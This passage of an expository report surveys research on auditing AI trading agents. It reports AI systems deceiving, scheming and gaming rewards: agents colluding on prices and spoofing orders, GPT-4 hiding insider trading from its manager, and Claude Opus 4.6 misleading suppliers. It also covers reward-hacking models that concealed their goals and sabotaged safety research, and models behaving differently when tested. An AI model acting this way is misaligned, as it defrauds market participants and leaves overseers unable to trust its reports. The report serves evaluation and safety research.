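Dou and colleagues call both results collusion, the first driven by "artificial intelligence" and the second by "artificial stupidity". Only the first is tacit collusion in the sense used here, because the second involves no punishment. In their simulations, reducing noise strengthened price-trigger collusion but weakened the learning bias. Giving more weight to future profits also strengthened price-trigger collusion but hardly affected the bias. An assessor with a simulator can change both settings and see which pattern appears.

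All the traders in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues expect real firms to converge on similarly basic algorithms too, because if one firm adopted a better one, its rivals would follow until nobody made much profit. This is plausible only if rivals catch up quickly. Otherwise the first firm to upgrade gains, as it would by cheating on a cartel. A shared supplier is a more convincing reason to expect firms' trading systems to be similar.

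### An audit that makes one trader cheat

Profits don't show whether trading systems are colluding or acting out of habit, so Tran and Yu designed an audit that tests directly whether traders punish cheating. They copy a running market, including every trader's history and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one trader to cheat for a single period, then let both markets continue. Because both markets use the same random draws, any difference in the rival's behavior should come from the cheating.

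Suppose two firms both charge 1.81 and the researchers make one of them charge 1.63 in the copy. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1. That alone doesn't prove punishment, since a firm that cares only about this period's profit will also lower its price a little when a competitor does. Tran and Yu calculate that such a firm would match 0.29 to 0.44 of a cut in the pairs they studied. They count a response as punishment if it is clearly larger than that and the cheating is unprofitable. In the Kyle market, they compare the response with that of a rival that doesn't change its orders at all.

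They also ran placebos, which are traders that can't collude. Some traded alone, and others were instructed or trained to consider only the current period. If a placebo earns as much as the suspected cartel, punishment can't explain the cartel's earnings.

Another test is to change the amount of noise in the market. Noise hides informed traders' orders, so with four times as much of it they should place orders four times as large, whether they compete or collude. Tran and Yu's index, which is 0 for competitive orders and 1 for a cartel's, should therefore stay the same. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, prompted to trade but not trained for it, scored −5.10 in a market with little noise, meaning they traded far more aggressively than competitors should. With four times the noise they scored 1.37, which is less aggressive than a cartel. Yet their orders had barely grown, from 0.80 to 0.93 per unit of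 value. An auditor who had seen only the noisier market might have accused them of colluding.

To check that the audit could catch a real cartel, the researchers told some traders to punish a rival that ordered too much. When these traders could see the rival's orders, the audit detected their response. When they could see only the total order flow, noise kept setting off their punishments, and the audit found no significant response to actual cheating. Finding no punishment is therefore weak evidence against collusion when traders can't see one another's orders.

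### What the trained traders had learned

The Q-learning programs that punished cheating in the pricing game didn't punish it in a Kyle market with an ordinary amount of noise. Across 600 markets, they reduced their orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's, yet when one cheated, its rivals didn't respond. The cheater gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs trained to consider only the current period traded even less, although the prospect of punishment couldn't affect their choices. When the researchers changed the learning rule so that the programs also learned what the orders they didn't place would have earned, they stopped reducing their orders. This strongly supports Dou and colleagues' account of over-pruning.

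The evidence for their other route is weaker. In Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, Tran and Yu's programs did trade more aggressively after a rival cheated, but not enough to deter cheating. The rival still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit.

Tran and Yu then trained small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, with GRPO. In *self-play*, where a model trades against copies of itself, it learned to order a quantity exactly equal to the value shown in its prompt. In a market with twice the usual noise, this happens to be close to what a cartel would order, and the copies earned about as much as a cartel would. But they did not respond to cheating at all, and the model ordered the same amount when it traded alone. In a market with the usual noise, a separate run learned the same rule and traded far too aggressively, earning only 30% of the competitive profit.

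The pricing game gave the clearest comparison because the researchers could vary the rival. Each unit costs a firm 1.00 to supply, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. The researchers trained models against three kinds of rival, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and ran the audit. The table shows the first run for each kind of rival.

| Rival during training | Price the copies charged | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Cheater's gain, in periods of competitive profit |
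|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 times | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| One that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 times | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| One that keeps undercutting | 2.00 | 1.49 times | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Through self-play, the model learned to add a fixed markup of 0.50 to cost. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices in the market by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73. In the original market, cutting the price lost money only because the price was already close to the competitive level.

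The second rival played tit-for-tat, charging whatever the model had charged in the previous period. Undercutting it won customers for one period and then lowered prices for both, so the model learned to keep its price high. The model didn't learn to punish cheating, because tit-for-tat never cuts its price first. When two copies of the trained model competed, either could have cheated profitably, but neither did. A similar model trained against a punishing rival in the Kyle market also kept its orders close to the cartel's and ignored cheating.

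The third rival cut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. The model learned to copy these cuts because the rival often returned to the monopoly price in the next period, and the model could then undercut it. Training rewarded the model only for exploiting a cheater. But when two copies of the model competed, copying price cuts made cheating unprofitable, which kept their prices high.

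This happened in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three other runs, the copies also charged high prices and matched cuts, but cheating was still profitable because they then took turns charging the low price, making the cheater the cheaper firm every other period. In the remaining two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The enforcement was also weak. In re-runs with price cuts of several sizes, cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money.

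No language model learned by itself to start the price war that would have stopped the cheating rival, even though the war would have earned the model about 5% more over a training session than the best alternative. Training can reinforce only responses that occur, and the models tried the very low price needed for a war at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war and credited the model for it, the model learned to start price wars in all four runs. In three of them, though, it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to start the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they had 30 times as much experience.

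Tran and Yu trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how a leading model would behave after months of training on trading profit. A larger model might try more options, although untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often than the small ones. The absence of punishment therefore doesn't establish a limit on what such training can produce.

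### When the prompt is what learns

A company can also improve a trading agent by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested this with two language model agents that set prices for competing products. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the full records and revised a set of strategic instructions that both agents shared. Tian told the revising model not to turn the instructions into a secret channel between the agents.

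The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any optimisation. Over three rounds of optimisation, their prices became steadier and their individual profits moved closer to the monopoly level. The same happened in markets that the optimiser hadn't seen. The revised instructions told the agents to keep relative discounts steady and avoid charging identical prices.

These results seem to conflict with Tran and Yu's finding that most prompted models don't collude, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as collusion. Tian judges it by prices and profits and never forces an agent to cheat, so the agents may have been following a shared pricing rule that neither would have defended if the other cheated. The evidence for improved coordination is also modest. Total profit didn't change significantly, and the fall in distance from monopoly profit had a p-value of 0.03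 in the third round, which is not very strong evidence when three rounds are compared with the starting point.

Tian's method gives a company a way to produce high prices without asking for them. The optimiser receives both firms' records and writes instructions for both, so it acts somewhat like a common supplier advising two competitors. An assessor can at least read the instructions, which is much easier than interpreting a network's weights. The next step would be to run a copy of the market, force one agent to undercut the other, and see whether the other retaliates.

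The agents' statements about their plans are a poor substitute for this test. In the pricing game, several open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. When Tran and Yu let traders send messages, Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of the relevant messages but didn't respond when its partner cheated.

Records of past prices can also mislead. In a study of GPT-4, Sara Fish and two co-authors treated a firm's tendency to follow its rival's earlier price as part of their evidence for punishment. Tran and Yu found the same tendency in a model they had told to consider only the current period, so it had no reason to punish.

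### From punishment to goals

Showing that a system punishes cheating establishes that it can sustain a cartel, but not that it has a learned goal, because a fixed habit can produce the same punishment. For example, the models trained against the cheating rival followed price rises as readily as cuts, and several pairs lost their high prices when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten. When the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, most of the trained models copied that exact number as their opening price.

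The best evidence of something more flexible comes from GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu tested without any further training. It matched 10% price cuts in full, although it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The researchers rebuilt one of those two sessions with the same history and the same written plan, which included matching price cuts, but told the model to maximise only the current period's profit. It then followed cuts by only 40% of their size, about what a firm with no interest in punishment would do. This suggests that it had been matching cuts to protect future profits. But the goal of long-run profit came from the prompt, and the comparison rests on four forced cuts in a single session.

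An assessor should therefore report separately whether a system punishes cheating and whether it does so flexibly. To test flexibility, the assessor can change the currency, the noise or the size of the cheat, and then block the usual punishment. For example, suppose a system normally matches price cuts and the assessor stops it from lowering its price. It might look for another way to make undercutting costly if it is pursuing high profits, but it would not if it has only learned to copy prices.

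The remedy depends on which of these is happening. A better learning rule eliminates the timid trading that over-pruning produces, and more varied training markets should change a fixed markup. Neither change removes the incentive to punish cheating if the reward still counts profits from many future periods.

### Auditing a real trading system

A trading firm can run the audit on its own system if it can copy the system into a simulated market. Language models that run on another company's servers are harder to copy exactly. When Tran and Yu ran two identical markets without forcing any trader to cheat, models running on the researchers' own machines gave the same answer in both markets in 94% to 98% of cases, compared with 23% to 45% for models reached through OpenAI's service. The extra randomness doesn't bias the result, but the audit needs more repetitions.

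The simulated market should resemble the one where the system trades, particularly in what traders can see. Aldridge notes that the order book is public on an ordinary exchange, while a dark pool, a type of private trading venue, hides orders until the trade is reported. A punishment strategy that works on an exchange might fail in a dark pool. Tran and Yu's Kyle market had one asset, no order book and, in the main language model experiments, a market maker that never changed its pricing rule. A real market maker would adjust its prices if informed traders started to hold back, so the cartel's profits might not come at its expense.

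Assessors should also force longer cheats than Tran and Yu did, because a system might punish the fifth aggressive order but not the first. If the firm retrains its system every week, the punishment may come only after retraining, so a test of a few periods on frozen copies would miss it. When competitors buy from the same supplier, assessors must pair the system with copies of itself. They should also pair it with different systems, since two copies may cooperate only because they share a pattern of behavior.

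Outsiders such as regulators usually can't copy the trading systems. They could instead ask a firm to trade more aggressively than usual in some markets and not in similar ones, then compare how its competitors respond. But the comparison markets would have different news and noise, so regulators would need many more of these tests to detect the same response than they would with copies.

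## Judging whether a trading system will manipulate, deceive or amplify a crisis

A trading system can do harm without colluding with others. If its reward is profit, it might mislead other traders, break a rule and hide it, or make money from a panic. Misleading traders requires some idea of how they react to orders. Hiding a broken rule requires predicting what supervisors know and what they would object to. Profiting from a panic requires predicting when others will have to sell.

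Learning agents have misled other traders in simulated markets, and language models have hidden misconduct in simulated companies. The idea that a trading system might learn to cause a panic is still conjecture.

### Fake orders

An exchange's order book lists the orders waiting to be filled, and a large number of buy orders suggests that the price will rise. *Spoofing* means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can fill them. For example, a trader who owns shares places large buy orders just below the market price and waits for others to raise their bids. The trader then sells the shares and cancels the buy orders.

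*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a program would learn to spoof from profit alone. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own estimates of the share's value and ten fast traders who predicted price moves from the order book. The program used Q-learning, and its only inputs were a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares or had unfilled orders. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd also trained a neural network to score any sequence of twenty order actions from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled spoofing.

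| Trader | Average daily profit | Average spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rules written by hand | $517 | 0.00 |
| Learner that could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 |
| Spoofing rules written by hand | $48,627 | 0.84 |
| Learner that could also place and cancel waiting orders | $61,764 | 0.76 |
| The same, with the score steering its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.04 |
| The same, with the score reducing its reward | $19,987 | 0.07 |

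The two unguided learners had the same reward and traded in the same market, but only one could place and cancel waiting orders. That learner made about 150 times as much profit, and it used the ability much as a spoofer would. Most of its profit came from the ten fast traders. It could profit without a detailed model of them because prices tended to rise after it placed buy orders.

Byrd did make spoofing easy to learn. One of the available actions cancelled old buy orders and replaced them near the current price, which is what a spoofer needs to do. The fast traders also followed fixed rules, so they kept reacting to fake orders however much they lost, whereas real traders would probably stop.

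Byrd's conclusion that the two guided learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof may be too generous. They earned about forty times as much as the honest traders, and when the score steered the learner's actions, the fast traders lost 47 times as much as they did to the learner that couldn't place waiting orders. The scoring network was trained on variations of a single hand-written strategy, so a low score could mean that the learner had found a kind of manipulation the network couldn't detect. Byrd acknowledges that his method can inhibit only what the network detects. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites work by Wang and Wellman in which spoofers adapted to evade successively better detectors, though their spoofing became less effective. An assessor should therefore check who is losing money to the system as well as a detector's output.

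Real markets may also reward spoofing. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) derives conditions under which a learning algorithm will spoof, and finds that Nasdaq data are favourable to spoofing. This is a model's prediction, and no algorithm was caught spoofing on the exchange. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) finds that an algorithm learns to spoof more often when it is more tolerant of the risk of holding unwanted stock. Spoofing carries this risk because someone may fill a fake order before the spoofer cancels it. Byrd suspects that such accidents explain his unguided learner's rare but very large losses. A builder who reduces the penalty for risk in a system's reward could therefore encourage spoofing without meaning to.

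### Moving the price itself

A trader can also manipulate a market with real orders. In a *pump and dump*, the trader buys until the price rises and then sells at the higher price. This normally fails because selling pushes the price back down. But it can work if one large order moves the price less than many small ones do.

Suppose an order for $n$ shares moves the price by $\sqrt{n}$ pence. A trader who buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by £1 and pays an average of about 50p a share above the starting price. Selling all 100 in a single order lowers the price by only 10p, so the trader sells for about 90p above the starting price and makes about 40p a share before costs.

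Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a market with this kind of price impact in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* The agent traded for 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last, which produced a small average profit when prices were fairly calm. When prices were very volatile, the researchers couldn't detect a profit.

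The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that the agent discovered manipulation on its own. The training reward included a term that rewarded buying at each step, and the agent had to sell at the end because it was required to finish with no shares. When the researchers reversed the sign of that term, the agent sold first instead. The experiment is more informative about when manipulation is profitable. Noise protected the market by hiding the small gains from moving the price.

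Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments didn't test the discovery of manipulation either. For example, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofing with predefined manipulative actions, so the agent had to learn only when to use them.

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, provide better evidence. Their market had 20,000 small investors who tended to buy after prices rose and sell after they fell. One large trader, controlled by a small neural network, learned by an evolutionary search that favoured whichever settings produced the most valuable portfolio after 2,000 trading days. The trained network repeated a cycle of about 222 days:

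- It bought heavily for about 26 days.
- It pushed the price up for about 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, which is called wash trading.
- It sold gradually for about 130 days.
- It waited about 28 days for the price to recover.

The network made money in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7%, or only about 4% a year over roughly eight years of trading. The researchers had made wash trading possible and programmed it to raise the price, so the network didn't invent the tactic. When they removed its effect on the price without retraining the network, the average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, so the network's profit didn't depend on raising the price this way.

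Manipulation can also be profitable when the trades lose money. A financial benchmark is a published figure, calculated from market prices, that determines payments under other contracts. Suppose a system raises a benchmark by a penny by buying at high prices, and loses £20,000 on those trades. If its owner holds a contract that pays £100,000 for each penny the benchmark rises, the owner gains £80,000 overall, but the trading record shows only the loss. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated such a market and used deep reinforcement learning to generate some of the manipulator's strategies. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more from the benchmark. Anyone on the other side of the benchmark contracts would lose. An assessor therefore needs a list of everything the owner holds, including contracts the system never trades.

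### Breaking a rule and hiding it

The best-known experiment on concealment is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at an invented firm. The manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a much better quarter. The model's search for safe trades went poorly, and a colleague forecast a downturn. Then an insider told the model about an unannounced merger. The model was also told that management disapproved of trading on such information.

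GPT-4 made the trade in about three quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it hid the real reason in its report to its manager, and it usually kept hiding it when questioned. Explicitly prohibiting insider trading reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

The experiment can't show that a profit reward teaches concealment, because nobody had trained GPT-4 to make trading profits. It does show that a general-purpose model could already predict what a manager would object to and leave it out of a report. But the researchers built the scenario to make cheating tempting. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so an assessor would have to test a current model rather than rely on GPT-4's percentages.

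Newer models have behaved dishonestly in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final account balance. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email, and some overcharge or try to trick it. Andon Labs reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, misled suppliers to get lower prices and promised a customer a refund that it decided not to send.

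As with GPT-4, the model's goal of making a profit came from the prompt. A model may also lie more readily if it recognises that it is playing a game, just as an honest person may bluff at poker. A high final balance doesn't show whether the model earned the money honestly, so the assessor has to read the emails.

### Profiting from a crisis

The conjecture about panics comes from *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. Hall (2024) imagined two trading systems based on neural networks.

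Hall's "Val" system estimates what assets are worth and buys those priced below its estimate. If Val outperforms human traders, investors move their money to it and to similar systems. This makes the market more efficient in normal times but also more uniform, so one surprise can make many systems fail together. His other system, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. Flo may learn that it makes the most money when markets are unstable. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, which nobody would notice on an ordinary day.

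Suppose a trading system would lose £2 million today on sales that push prices down and raise the chance of a crash tomorrow from 5% to 30%. If a crash would earn it £10 million, the sales raise its expected earnings tomorrow by £2.5 million, which is more than it loses today. But if training credits each order with only the same day's profit, the system won't be rewarded for these sales.

Flo would also have to learn that its own sales can cause a crash. It couldn't learn this from historical prices, because its orders can't change them. It would need a simulator in which orders move prices, or a great deal of live trading, because crashes are rare. This is a serious weakness in the conjecture, though a realistic simulator could remove it. Zhou and colleagues' trader did learn to create price swings and profit from them, but the swings were modest cycles, not crashes.

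The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) turned Hall's idea into an official warning that autonomous trading models might learn that stress events are profitable and act to make them more likely. It added that the models might manipulate markets or collude without the human manager's knowledge. The Bank presented this as a possible future, and Hall had called his argument a thought experiment, so neither reported an actual case. The Bank also noted that AI could make markets more resilient, for example by helping firms manage risk.

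### When many agents react alike

A crisis can also get worse without any system trying to profit from it. Suppose fifty funds each sell when the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each fund's sales lower the price by another 0.1%. If they all use the same model and sell after a 3% fall, the total fall reaches 8%. If their triggers are spread evenly between 3% and 10%, only the fund with the 3% trigger sells, because its sales bring the fall to 3.1% and the next fund won't sell until the fall reaches 3.14%.

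This was one of the main concerns in Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*, a speech that Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave on 30 June. She warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives had drifted. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on simulations to find out which design features cause agents to herd. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April that its tests would focus on herding.

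Breeden also suggested exploring market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the speech might mark a change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

A market-wide stop has an advantage over switching off individual systems because nobody has to work out during a crash which one is at fault. In the example of the fifty funds, stopping trading at 4% would prevent half of the fall, at least until trading resumed. But a stop also blocks people who need to sell for ordinary reasons. And if systems learn where the threshold is, they may rush to sell before the price reaches it.

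### How autonomous trading systems are now

Public information about this comes mostly from surveys and from regulators' conversations with firms. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures cover uses ranging from fraud detection to customer support, so they are weak evidence about trading.

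The Bank of England also spoke to high-speed trading firms and to hedge funds that trade by systematic rules, and found in 2025 that autonomous AI trading models didn't yet appear to be widely used. Firms that used neural networks mostly built them into rule-based systems with human involvement. Some were experimenting with networks that would decide on their own what to buy and when, but they didn't have enough good data and worried about unpredictable losses. In June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly.

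If a neural network only predicts prices and fixed rules place the orders, the network's training doesn't reward spoofing. The assessor should instead examine the rules and how the firm chooses between versions of the whole system. A network that chooses its own orders and learns from the resulting profit needs all the tests below. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, so an outsider can't assume that a particular system is the safer, prediction-only kind.

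### Tests for manipulation

A simulated market needs to include traders that the system can fool. The assessor should run the trained system against traders who react to the order book and then against traders who ignore it. If it keeps placing fake orders in the second run, where they don't move the price and each message still costs money, it is probably acting from habit.

The sequence of a system's orders is better evidence of spoofing than the number it cancels, because honest traders also cancel orders when prices change. In Byrd's example, a spoofer buys shares, places three more buy orders, sells the shares and then cancels the three orders. To measure how much the cancelled orders added to the system's profit, the assessor can copy the market, as Tran and Yu did, and delete those orders from the copy. If the profit on the system's real trades disappears, it came from misleading other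 traders.

The assessor should next block the suspected tactic. A system that can't cancel orders may pump the price instead. Byrd's spoofing score might not detect this, but rivals' losses and price movements could still reveal it.

To test whether a system's stake in a crisis affects its trading, the assessor can give it the same falling market twice, once with holdings that gain from a crash and once with holdings that lose. Some difference is natural, since an honest trader also sells to limit losses. It is more informative to compare the system with a second copy trained in a simulator where its orders don't move prices. If only the original sells at a loss just before a crash it would profit from, it has probably learned to use its influence on the market. Hall recommends designing stress tests to expose hidden reactions like this and repeating them, because a system that keeps learning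 can change.

### Tests for concealment

To test a language model that trades, the assessor can plant forbidden information, such as a message about an unannounced merger. In a comparison group, the same news should come from a public announcement, so that the trade is legitimate. Other runs should vary the pressure from management and the apparent chance that the trades will be checked. A model that never uses the tip in 200 runs could still use it up to about 1.5% of the time.

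After each trade, the assessor should ask the model for a report and compare that report with a log of every message the model opened and every order it placed. Separate software should keep the log so the model can't edit it. If the model opened the tip at 10:02, bought at 10:03 and then reported that it had relied on public research, the report is suspect.

The assessor can't tell from the log why the model bought the shares, because it might have bought them without the tip. To find out, the assessor can restart the model many times from just before 10:02 with the tip removed. If the model buys in 80% of runs with the tip and 10% without it, the tip caused most of the purchases, and a report that leaves it out is misleading.

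Some models behave differently when they are being tested, as Breeden noted. Firms should therefore also compare reports with the log for live trades, where the model has fewer signs of a test to respond to. They should send any report that doesn't match the log to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the profit.

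## Testing whether a narrow objective has changed the model more widely

A model trained to sell headphones may learn to invent claims about battery life, and checking its sales messages will reveal that. But the retailer may also use the model to answer complaints, write code or advise staff, and the sales training could have changed how it behaves in those tasks too. An assessor therefore has to test it on work unrelated to selling.

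Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly well beyond that task. Most of the evidence comes from models trained on insecure code, bad advice or programming tests they could cheat on. Hardly anyone has run the same tests on models trained to win attention, profit or votes.

### Bad code and bad financial advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the trained models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

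The researchers also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so neither further training on code nor insecure code by itself was enough to cause the misalignment. It seems to come from training a model to give harmful code to people who haven't asked for it.

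In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including personal finance. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, with three runs of each. All the sets of wrong answers led to broad misalignment, and the correct ones didn't. When someone needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

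In the experiment closest to finance, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), these data sets lead models to recommend self-harm or express a wish to take over the world when asked about other subjects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar data set of advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets or borrow to speculate.

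*Activation Oracles* also reports a harder test, in which ordinary chat made up half the training data. Of six models, only Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice remained clearly misaligned, in 18% of answers, plus or minus 8 points. Google's Gemma-2-9B showed almost no misalignment after training on the same advice. This difference makes it hard to conclude that finance is an especially dangerous subject, and Wang and colleagues found that bad advice caused about the same amount of misalignment in every field they tried.

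These models also learned to give bad financial advice, which is different from learning to make money. A trading system penalized for risk would often lose reward by following that advice.

Dishonesty can spread in the same way. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions, then gave them a reason to lie and checked whether their answers changed. In one case, a model told customers that a product was healthy despite knowing it was under investigation for harmful substances. On one set of these tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.0 for honesty after training on wrong medical answers, compared with 55.1 after training on correct ones. But on another set, training on wrong mathematics made the model more honest.

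### When a model learns to cheat

Developers rarely train models on deliberately harmful answers, but they often use rewards that a model can cheat. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during realistic reinforcement learning. The models also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

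Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI and worked on the original insecure-code experiment, described these results in an interview with Qureshi (2026). When a user asked one model about its goals, it reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then replied that it wanted to be helpful. Researchers also used a model as a coding assistant on a real safety project, and it tried to sabotage the work.

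MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but broad misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had discovered cheating did it nearly every time. Their misalignment scores rose as they cheated more, while the scores of models trained with the loopholes closed did not. Models that had permission to cheat scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

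In one of Jose and Stastny's tests, the model plays a firm's trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The test checks whether the model invents a violation to frame a colleague.

The evidence on cheating is less consistent than the evidence on bad advice. Jose and Stastny cite another replication (Golechha and colleagues, 2026) that found no measurable benefit from permission. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the cheating itself spread to unfamiliar kinds of task. An assessor should record cheating and malice separately, because one may spread to new settings without the other.

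### Why bad behaviour might spread

Evans's leading explanation is that a chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that training changes that character. A character who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be very odd. The model's pretraining data probably includes few people like that, but it includes many who are bad in general.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts by assigning a probability of 98.99% to the assistant being a helpful character, 1% to it being a generally bad one, and 0.01% to it being one that is bad only when writing code. The helpful character writes insecure code by accident once in a thousand replies, while the two bad characters always write it. After two replies with insecure code, the probability that the assistant is generally bad rises to about 99%. If the user asked for insecure code to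 teach a class, all three characters would supply it, so the probabilities wouldn't change. Real networks don't literally do this calculation, but it fits both the control with the teacher and the effect of permission to cheat.

Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million components and looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers. Strengthening one component, associated with toxic characters, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some models trained to give bad answers.

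*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is not the full explanation. They repeated the bad-advice experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Safety training may still offer some protection during reinforcement learning, where models without it became more misaligned than models with it.

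Models trained on rewards they can cheat may instead learn to seek reward, whatever character they play. Qureshi's summary of the interview includes this as a limit on Evans's account. A model with a generally bad character should misbehave even when nobody is scoring it, while a model that seeks reward should behave well wherever that scores best.

A model's answers about cheating don't show whether learning to cheat will change its behavior more widely. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Its answers then favored cheating, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents.

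### Rewarding success with an audience

Every training reply in Betley and colleagues' main experiment was harmful, but when a company trains a model on sales, most of the successful pitches may be honest. In El and Zou's experiment, the probes flagged fewer than 3% of the pitches as misleading, even after training. If Evans is right about characters, an exaggerated pitch is also weaker evidence of a bad character than a hidden security hole, because plenty of ordinary salespeople exaggerate. Training on sales might make a model pushy in every conversation without making it malicious. A trading system learns even less about character when it learns to place smaller orders.

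Including honest examples in the training data doesn't remove the risk. When bad medical advice made up only 1% of Hu and colleagues' otherwise ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25%, but Llama's fell by only 8%. Training for persuasion can also produce far more dishonesty than El and Zou found, as it did when Wei and colleagues trained models to act as prosecutors.

A model can also become broadly misaligned without harmful examples to copy. Wang and colleagues found this when they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in code, health, law and car maintenance. But their reward favoured wrong answers directly, whereas customers reward a false claim only when it persuades them better than a true one.

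Hu and colleagues ran the closest published test of training a model for an audience's approval. Llama-3.1-8B played a therapist, and GPT-4o-mini played the users and rated their satisfaction. Some users were "biased", such as a recovering alcoholic who wanted encouragement to drink. The researchers kept the 10,000 best-rated of about 20,000 conversations, trained the therapist model on them, and tested it for deception in unrelated situations.

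| Share of biased users | Answers classed as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% |
| None | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that a model becomes noticeably more deceptive when just 10% of its users are biased. Their percentages imply that each model gave fewer than 200 scored answers, so the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% amounts to about five answers and could easily be chance. The rise when all users were biased is more convincing, but those users approved of harmful advice, so it doesn't test the effect of ordinary customers either.

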